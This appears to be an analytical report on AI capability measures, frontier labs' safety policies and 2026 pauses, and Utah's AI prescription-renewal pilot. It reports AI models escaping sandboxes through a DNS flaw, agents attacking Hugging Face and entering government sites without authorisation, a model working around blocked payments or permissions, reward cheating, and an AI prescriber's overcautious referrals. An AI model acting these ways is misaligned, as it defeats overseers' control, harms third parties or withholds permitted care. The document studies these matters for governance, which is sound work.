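A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word in the text a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. They measure it after pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text.

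*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal for laboratories to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Pachocki had already published OpenAI's losses going back to GPT-3.5.

A laboratory can take this measure early, before it has turned the model into a product. It also needs no effort to draw out the model's best performance, because pretraining teaches the model to predict text, and a model at that stage probably has less opportunity to hold back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one such measure. He quotes a comment that it is much better than counting computing power, because much of the recent progress comes from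 using that power more efficiently.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's losses in reply and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected to basing a limit on loss because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well and teaches it skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his figures, which compare loss with a capability index called AECI.

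| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that a laboratory can change its measured loss by changing how it arranges training or formats the test. For example, a laboratory that measures loss on code could leave some code out of pretraining and teach it later. The loss would look worse, but the finished model might be just as capable. Laboratories also measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. A common limit would need a shared set of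 text that somebody keeps out of everyone's training data.

He also argues that a limit on loss would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Rewards can teach a model to cheat, so the limit might restrict the ability that loss measures while making behaviour worse.

The figures are a strong argument against using loss alone, but OpenAI proposed combining it with other measurements. GPT-4.5's low loss may also have been a fair warning of what the model could have done with more reinforcement learning. Loss therefore seems useful as an early safeguard trigger, for deciding when a laboratory should prepare better tests and protections. The laboratory would have to test the finished model again, even if its loss was high. A low loss could not justify giving an agent more autonomy, because predicting text well is no evidence that the agent will stay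 within its task.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking several things at once: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. The oversight measure is the most useful addition because it shows whether the safeguards have kept up. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor these figures, so the laboratory that wants to pass the trigger would not be the only one measuring it.

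## How AI laboratories' policies gate the next stage

A laboratory that measures loss, or anything else, still has to decide what to do when the figure reaches a certain level. The largest AI developers publish safety policies for this purpose. Each policy names abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections the developer wants in place by the time a model has them. Most of the gates in these policies apply before customers see the model, to decisions about whether to train it, let staff use it or release it.

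Most of the promises are voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, but Anthropic and OpenAI address these legal duties in separate documents, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

### The pause rule of 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the original policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of capability and the protections each would need. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk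 acceptable.

This policy combined a safeguard trigger with a release trigger. If a model scored high on a capability evaluation, the laboratory took on additional duties, and it could continue the work once it had fulfilled them. Neither sales nor the behaviour of other laboratories affected the result.

The first version also required Anthropic to repeat its evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) or every three months, and to show that the model was still a sixfold increase short of the threshold. After a fourfold increase, a model with that margin would still be short by a factor of 1.5 when it was next tested. Without such a margin, a model could cross the threshold between tests.

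Anthropic found this hard to carry out. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) reports that in the first year one round of evaluations was three days late, some evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The last problem matters far more than the delay, because the rule depended on that margin. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the three months to six and dropped the fixed margin because the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure. It also replaced tests chosen in advance with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold.

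The required protections changed too. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, and that a few employees able to steal the model added little to that danger. Eight days later it applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The reasoning may well be right, but the company changed the requirement just before having to meet it.

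### Why the thresholds became harder to apply

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required a comparable argument only after a model crossed the threshold. This is a good way to handle an ambiguous threshold, because the developer takes the precautions even when it cannot tell whether a model has crossed it.

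Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes the company as saying its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected.

Version 3.0 of the new policy had the same difficulty. It set the threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 specified the rate of progress. The two are very different. If computing power grows threefold a year and better methods make it three times as effective each year, one year's progress is a ninefold gain and two years' progress is an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve far less in a year, since they would still have to wait for computers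 to run their experiments.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, AI that doubles the rate of progress does not cross the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown, because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. Suppose progress without AI's help slowed from ninefold a year to threefold, and AI restored it to ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate, because two years at threefold also make ninefold, but overall progress would be no faster than before. A laboratory could therefore hand much of its research to AI without crossing the threshold, unless its models could replace the entire research staff at a competitive cost, which also counts as crossing it.

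In May 2026 Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help an expert-backed team make a weapon far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Now the model must be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would need, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19. A model that greatly speeds up the specialist's work but cannot replace them would arguably have met the old condition but would not meet the new one.

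These are real problems of definition, and a threshold nobody can apply is useless. But each time, the company that changed the threshold had models near it.

### Risk reports, a roadmap and recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps capability thresholds but drops the unconditional pause. Anthropic makes a collective-action argument for the change: if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

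The argument depends on how rivals respond. Suppose five laboratories each impose a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, about 5% in total. If one pauses, the total falls to about 4%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it makes the other four more than a quarter riskier, perhaps because they win the fifth's customers and feel less pressure to match its precautions. That is possible, but the claim needs evidence in each case.

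Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | Maintain or improve its current filters, access controls and security | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
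| Replacing the rare experts needed for new weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, with much stronger security |
| Sabotaging an organisation that relies on the AI | Describe the AI's abilities, behaviour and monitoring in risk reports | Make a strong argument that the AI will not commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much likelier |
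| Automating AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, assess alignment and fund ambitious security research | Make strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, the company's own staff and the AI itself |

The third row shows how much the consequence has changed. When an AI becomes able to sabotage the laboratory that relies on it, Anthropic's own plan is to report on the situation. The company also expects to meet the recommendation in the last column, but does not guarantee that it will.

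Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers what the models can do, how they behave, which protections are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether its assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on rivals creating similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve.

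A report can include evidence that a single score would miss, such as signs that a model has started hiding what it does even though it is no better at hacking. But as a trigger, its only threshold is whether it persuades two executives who are also responsible for the company's growth, so an unsafe model is blocked only if they find the argument for it unconvincing. Outside reviewers will see some of the reports, and at least 200 employees get an unredacted copy, so people with less to gain from the launch can object.

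The published risk analysis can also come too late to serve as a gate. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model that only staff are using, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, so the model can enter the stage before the analysis appears.

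One of the roadmap's safety goals was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that did at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty at finding ways past the filters on biological and chemical weapons. The bounty pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties run from April to September. The goal had a measure, a threshold and a deadline, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded and had not promised to pause if it failed. It calls such goals public targets, as opposed to hard commitments.

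Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises "that many people relied upon when making important decisions". Someone who joined the company because it had promised to pause would have a fair complaint. Mowshowitz expects the new documents to have some influence on what Anthropic does, but thinks they are designed around flexibility. Anthropic has since clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, and would strongly consider doing so. Every company has that freedom without a policy. The old rule was valuable because it limited that freedom before there was a lucrative model waiting for release.

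### When rivals' conduct decides

An appendix to the RSP lists the cases in which Anthropic still commits to delay. All of them depend on other developers and apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors have or will soon have such models, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If one competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't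 necessarily delay.

| What Anthropic knows about rivals | Must it delay a highly capable model that it cannot show to be safe? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none is close | Yes, while it keeps a significant lead |
| Some are close, with strong evidence that all are careful | Yes, until it matches them |
| Some are close and at least one is careless | No |
| Some are close and the evidence about their safety is weak | No firm commitment |

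A promise would require the greatest sacrifice in the third row's case, where the pressure to release would probably also be greatest. The fourth row's case may be the most common, since laboratories keep much of their security and alignment work secret. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

A rival's progress is no evidence about whether Anthropic's model is safe. Suppose the tests are perfect but the two cases in which Anthropic's policy is binding apply only 30% of the time. Every safe model passes the gate, and so do 70% of unsafe ones unless Anthropic chooses to stop them. A safe model is then about 1.4 times (1/0.7) as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so passing lowers a 10% risk that the model is unsafe only to 7.2%. Better tests would not help, because the policy does not always require Anthropic to stop a model that fails them.

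Conditional promises have some merit. A laboratory has less to lose by showing restraint if it expects others to do the same, and two laboratories that make such promises could in principle hold each other back. But each needs convincing evidence of what the other is doing. Without it, both can carry on without breaking a promise. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge all developers' safety arguments, which would remove much of this problem.

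### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* keeps more of the original structure. OpenAI tracks abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It does not release a model that reaches the High threshold in any of them until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical threshold, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

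The current major version, from April 2025, also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

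OpenAI's clause on relaxing safeguards is better designed than Anthropic's appendix because it puts the burden of proof on relaxing them. In doubtful cases OpenAI's safeguards stay in place, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay does not take effect. But staying ahead of the least careful developer is a low standard if that developer has hardly any safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether the extra risk is meaningful.

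The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research. Early-warning tests are meant to alert the company before a model reaches one of these levels. Once a model reaches a level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the company also reviews safety cases for large-scale internal use.

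| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Capabilities, behaviour and protections, weighed together in a report | Capability in three areas, then the adequacy of safeguards | Capability in several areas, then the adequacy of a safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Company leadership, on an internal group's advice | Internal governance bodies |
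| Consequence at the threshold | Follow its own plan; must delay only in certain competitive situations | Hold the release at High; protect development too at Critical | Hold the release until the safety case is accepted |
| Effect of rivals | Can remove the duty to delay | Can lower the required safeguards, on conditions | The February 2025 version warned that adoption might depend on other developers |

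None of the three laboratories accepts revenue as grounds for a release, but all have at some point made allowances for competition. Commercial momentum can influence the decision indirectly, because a laboratory can cite a rival's product to justify a release.

In a 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The totals ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52%. The most common gaps included a lack of specific conditions for pausing development, and Anthropic removed its unconditional pause after the study came out. The scores rate the written frameworks and don't measure how carefully companies follow them. Several decisions in 2026 show how the laboratories acted under pressure.

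### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages in a model's life. During research, the main protection is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Before and during staff use, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely. Public release requires further protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. The company has to review the model before staff use and again before release. Treating staff use as a separate stage makes sense, because a model that employees trust with passwords and company code can do a lot of damage before the public has access to it.

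Models proved hard to contain even at the research stage. In September 2026 a research model gained limited access to the internet, and on the 20th OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that experimental models had exploited a flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. It was the second such pause. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) notes that OpenAI had upgraded its security after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, but that the upgrades had proved insufficient.

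The trigger was a single incident. That is a reasonable threshold for a sandbox, because a sealed sandbox should never leak. Months without a leak would have been much weaker evidence, because a model may not have looked for a way out yet.

The condition for resuming was looser. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition includes no test or outside judge, and OpenAI had presumably been confident in its earlier upgrades too.

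Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment for holes. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Removing the connection is the most convincing of these changes, because it does not depend on how the model behaves. Thirty-five seconds is a long time for software. If 1,000 copies of an agent each take one action a second, they take 35,000 actions before the last one stops.

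Three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Such a requirement would make it possible to check a developer's claim to be "confident".

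OpenAI accepted a commercial cost by leaving its most advanced training idle for 11 days. It was also under pressure to act, because it had recently disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were about to meet the president. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the decision came from the incident itself.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

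On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for hacking. Given suitable tools, Astra could find unknown security holes and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step direction. Reaching the threshold acted as a safeguard trigger, which meant OpenAI had to strengthen its protections but could still release the model once it judged them good enough.

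Four weeks later OpenAI shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which makes an agent more useful but also more likely to look for a way around a blocked payment or a missing permission. OpenAI had to weigh the added usefulness against such unauthorised behaviour.

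Here OpenAI used a behaviour evaluation as a release trigger, and held back a finished product because the model failed the company's own alignment tests. This is the clearest case of this kind in 2026. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, even though it would normally want something new to sell there.

OpenAI has not published the bar, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether another company would have released it. A replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Repeated attempts weaken a test. If an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing, and a developer tries three unsafe versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is

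1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

A new set of tests, particularly one the developer did not choose, protects against this. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models in Gray Swan's comparison, which is some evidence that OpenAI had corrected the behaviour rather than just retrying until a version passed.

### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced several delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the industry must slow down enough to build AI safely, but that a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable. The delays stop different activities, so they need to be considered separately.

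Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because the filters meant to block misuse were not yet good enough. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the filters fell below the standard "we believe more capable models require". The pause resembles the 2023 pause rule, since protections had not kept up with the models' capabilities. It also has a usable condition for ending, since Anthropic can measure how many attacks get past the filters. Amodei includes it among "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment", and postponing a product does cost sales. Anthropic separately limited staff use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

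The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. No incident prompted the decision. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety projects, where 100 people would do about 12 person-years of work in six weeks.

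Executives judged that safety work was behind and chose a date without using a measured trigger, and Amodei may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January. Acting before an incident is better than waiting for one, as OpenAI did, but executives can easily declare an unmeasured condition satisfied when the computers are ready. The delay mainly affects future products, because the current models stay on sale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a framework on the pace of development around the time training is due to start. That framework could provide a measured trigger.

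Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. The median estimate is only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, each day without pretraining postpones those capabilities by one to two hours. The model of AI progress is uncertain, but even if the estimate were three times too low, the postponement would be about a week.

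That figure is less conclusive than it seems. The measure barely worked if the aim was to slow AI down. But if the aim was to train the next model with better protections, time is the wrong test, and Anthropic should show in January what the 100 people achieved.

The last measure is a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from designing their successors faster than people can check those successors.

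The 14-day wait is a pure calendar trigger, so a dangerous model passes it as easily as a safe one. Any evidence has to come from what people do during the wait. If staff ran 10,000 monitored tasks in that time, a fault that occurs in one task in 5,000 would have about an 86% chance of appearing at least once. The gate would also need a rule for what happens if the fault appeared.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that AI systems may need only six more generations, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks. Lifland is more positive. If Anthropic kept the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, he expects it to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would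 be about two months and about three and a half to five months, respectively. The 14-day rule has more effect than the six-week postponement because it applies again to every new model. It could also put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage, since rivals may use their newest models for research immediately.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about what should trigger a slowdown across the industry. Amodei prefers to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities until safety and security have improved to match, partly because this rewards developers for making their models safer. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, and doubts that anyone can yet judge safety arguments well enough to avoid disputed decisions. A cap requires no such judgement, though it holds back a careful laboratory as much as a careless one. Amodei's rule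 gives developers better incentives, but it works only if someone can reliably tell when safeguards are good enough, and laboratories have found this the hardest part of their own thresholds to define.

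## Human review and audits, with the Utah prescribing pilots

An AI that does routine medical work is simpler to check than a laboratory's safeguards, because a doctor can review its decisions. Utah's gates for AI prescribing rely on this kind of review. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, has handled prescription renewals in the state under a temporary agreement that suspends some licensing rules. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle, answers questions about side effects and other medicines, and pays $4. The AI may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a new one or change a dose. The list of drugs it could renew began with about 190, none of them controlled substances.

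### Doctronic's three phases

The stages and benchmarks come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. All parties signed it in October 2025, although "Draft" remains in the title. The last column uses the rule of three (3/n).

| Phase | Patients | When a doctor reviews the renewal | Serious harm still plausible after a clean run |
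|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Always, before it goes to the pharmacy | 1.2% |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Always, but afterwards | 0.24%, counting all 1,250 |
| Three | Everyone else | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number reviewed |

If the system later renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month, a rate of 1.2% would mean 12 seriously harmful renewals a month, and 0.24% would mean two or three. Because doctors can stop bad renewals in phase one, the state should count the bad renewals that the AI would have sent without a doctor's review.

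The agreement lists benchmarks for each phase. The phase one benchmarks are the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, how often the AI and the reviewing physicians agree, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human. Phase three adds speed and a customer satisfaction score.

None of these benchmarks has a pass mark, so officials have to choose what counts as good enough after they have seen the results. Doctronic can't simply move itself to the next stage, because the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Several of the benchmarks also measure commercial appeal. An AI that stopped asking awkward questions would approve more requests, finish sooner and probably please more customers.

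The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter approach for clinical pilots in general, in which a tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric agreement rate and can't advance if it misses a benchmark. That is the right rule, and Doctronic's agreement needs a numeric benchmark too. The patient count alone can't show that the system is safe. Like California's test miles, it has an evidence ratio of about 1, because a dangerous system is about as likely to reach its 250th patient as a safe one.

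Doctronic also has a financial reason to stop having doctors review each renewal as soon as it can. According to Medical Economics (2026), the company says the $4 fee covers identity checks and retrieving medical records. If a doctor who costs $150 an hour spent three minutes on each renewal, that review alone would cost $7.50.

### What the 250 counts

Accounts of the first gate differ. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) says doctors review the first 250 patients, while Medical Economics says they review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. The signed agreement supports Mello's account. The state has since changed the rule so that each medication group advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. The state must still approve the move to phase two.

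The new rule is much better. Under the old one, nearly all of the first 250 patients could have been renewing vitamin D and hay fever tablets, and the AI would then have been allowed to renew blood thinners without prior review.

It also makes the pilot much slower. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports, from state data obtained by journalists, that the pilot received 2,317 requests from January to September and the AI completed fewer than 600 renewals. At most two medication groups could therefore have reached 250 reviewed prescriptions by September. The drug list in the agreement has at least nine classes. If the medication groups follow those classes, they need at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions in total, which would take nearly three years at that pace. The pilot can last three years at most, even if the state grants both extensions.

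Counting prescriptions instead of patients weakens the evidence slightly. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, says many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the AI has misunderstood a patient's medical history, it may get all of that patient's renewals wrong.

Sources also conflict on phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires doctors to review all 1,000 renewals, and the state's list of changes to the agreement doesn't mention a reduction. The agreement should take precedence because it binds the company, and the 10% figure probably belongs to phase three. If five of the 1,000 renewals were dangerous, a full review could find all five, while a random 10% sample would have a 59% chance of including none of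 them.

### The first five months

The state published early results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who judged 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

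The table converts these figures to counts per 1,000 cases, assuming that a physician who called a referral overly cautious would have renewed the prescription.

| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI referred the case | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The AI and the first physician agreed on 848 cases, or 85%. That sounds good, but an AI that renewed everything without reading a word would have agreed with the physicians on 742. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Here chance alone would produce about 61% agreement, so

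kappa = (0.848 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The AI clearly does better than chance, but by less than an agreement rate of 91% suggests.

Doctronic's public figure is 97%. To get it, a second physician looked at the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and the renewal counted as appropriate if either physician accepted it. As Fierce Healthcare notes, some disagreement between reviewers is normal, and it is fair to ask whether the first one was too strict. But the published method doesn't include a second look at the 91% that the first physician accepted, so a second opinion could only raise the score. Two physicians who each accepted just 83% of renewals, independently of each other, would also produce a figure of 97%:

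1 − 0.17² ≈ 0.97

Adam Oskowitz, the company's other co-chief executive, said Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more medications, which would reduce the overly cautious referrals. This would help patients who now wait unnecessarily. But it would also change the system that the physicians had reviewed, and the extra approvals would come from the cases that were hardest for the AI. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state welcomes overcaution in a new system and says "we aren't rushing" to reduce it.

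### What agreement measures

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations. They may have been fair, but their employer can't leave phase one until their reviews look good. Even an impartial reviewer can slip into approving whatever the AI recommends, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. Doctronic could test for this by having physicians decide some cases before they see the AI's answer, and by planting a few wrong recommendations among the real ones.

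Even honest and attentive reviewers would miss some errors, because they judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information that the AI had gathered. If that information doesn't include a patient's kidney failure, neither the AI nor the physician can account for it, and the two agree. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers who found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes, although some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. High concordance therefore has an evidence ratio close to 1 for errors of this kind.

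Doctors and an AI can also share a mistaken belief, so reviewing individual renewals is a poor way to discover that a drug shouldn't be on the list at all. Doctronic's original list included flecainide, one of the two heart drugs that raised the death rate in the CAST trial. Before that trial, an AI that gave flecainide to heart attack survivors with premature heartbeats would have agreed with many of their doctors. The drug still has legitimate uses, but Utah has since removed it from the list, along with butalbital, a sedative used for headaches.

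The result also depends on which question the reviewers answer. In its application, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Both figures come from the same visits, so a company that could choose its definition of agreement after seeing the results could meet almost any pass mark.

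A concordance rate also gives every disagreement equal weight. Two systems might each disagree with doctors in 3% of cases, one by renewing antihistamines a month too long and the other by missing dangerous drug interactions. Doctronic did rate the risk in each disagreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after launch, reports that no disagreement was rated above "minor-to-moderate" and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

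The best argument for the pilot is that ordinary renewals often get little attention. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should need access to patients' health records, and compares the information available in the pilot with what doctors routinely have when they renew a prescription. An AI that asks every patient about side effects may well do better than a busy clinic that approves a refill without reviewing it. That possibility is a strong reason to run the pilot, and testing it would require a comparison group of ordinary renewals, judged by the same reviewers with full medical records.

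Concordance is therefore more useful for stopping a promotion than for granting one. If doctors often reject the AI's renewals, something is probably wrong, but a low rejection rate rules out only the mistakes that a doctor can see from the AI's notes.

### The medical board's demand

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signers objected that the state had told them about the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that every refill calls for a clinical reassessment, because patients can otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

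The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that a licensed physician was approving every renewal in phase one, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. Officials added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and they invited the board to examine concordance and escalation figures with them.

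That answer was reasonable for the patients of April 2026 but weaker as a defense of the gate, since phase one is meant to show whether doctors can step back from reviewing renewals. In June, the American College of Physicians raised concerns about any AI approving renewals without a physician's review at the time, and wanted independently validated evidence before the system gained autonomy. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also warned that review would become episodic.

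The state then formed a joint working group with the board. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, lists outside validation of the company's data and better access to health records among the improvements. The slides also report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement between reviewers is a better benchmark than a round number like 95% because it allows for honest differences between doctors. But an AI can repeat the same mistake with every patient who has the same condition, whereas doctors make different mistakes from one another.

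According to Nonalgorithmic, ten volunteer clinicians are doing the independent review instead of an official auditor. The same state data include 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If those 13 were among the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, the rate was at least 2.2%. These disagreements don't show that patients were harmed, and two doctors might also object to 2% of a clinic's renewals. But at 1,000 renewals a month, that rate would produce about 22 such cases, and the smallest sample that phase three allows would contain about one of them.

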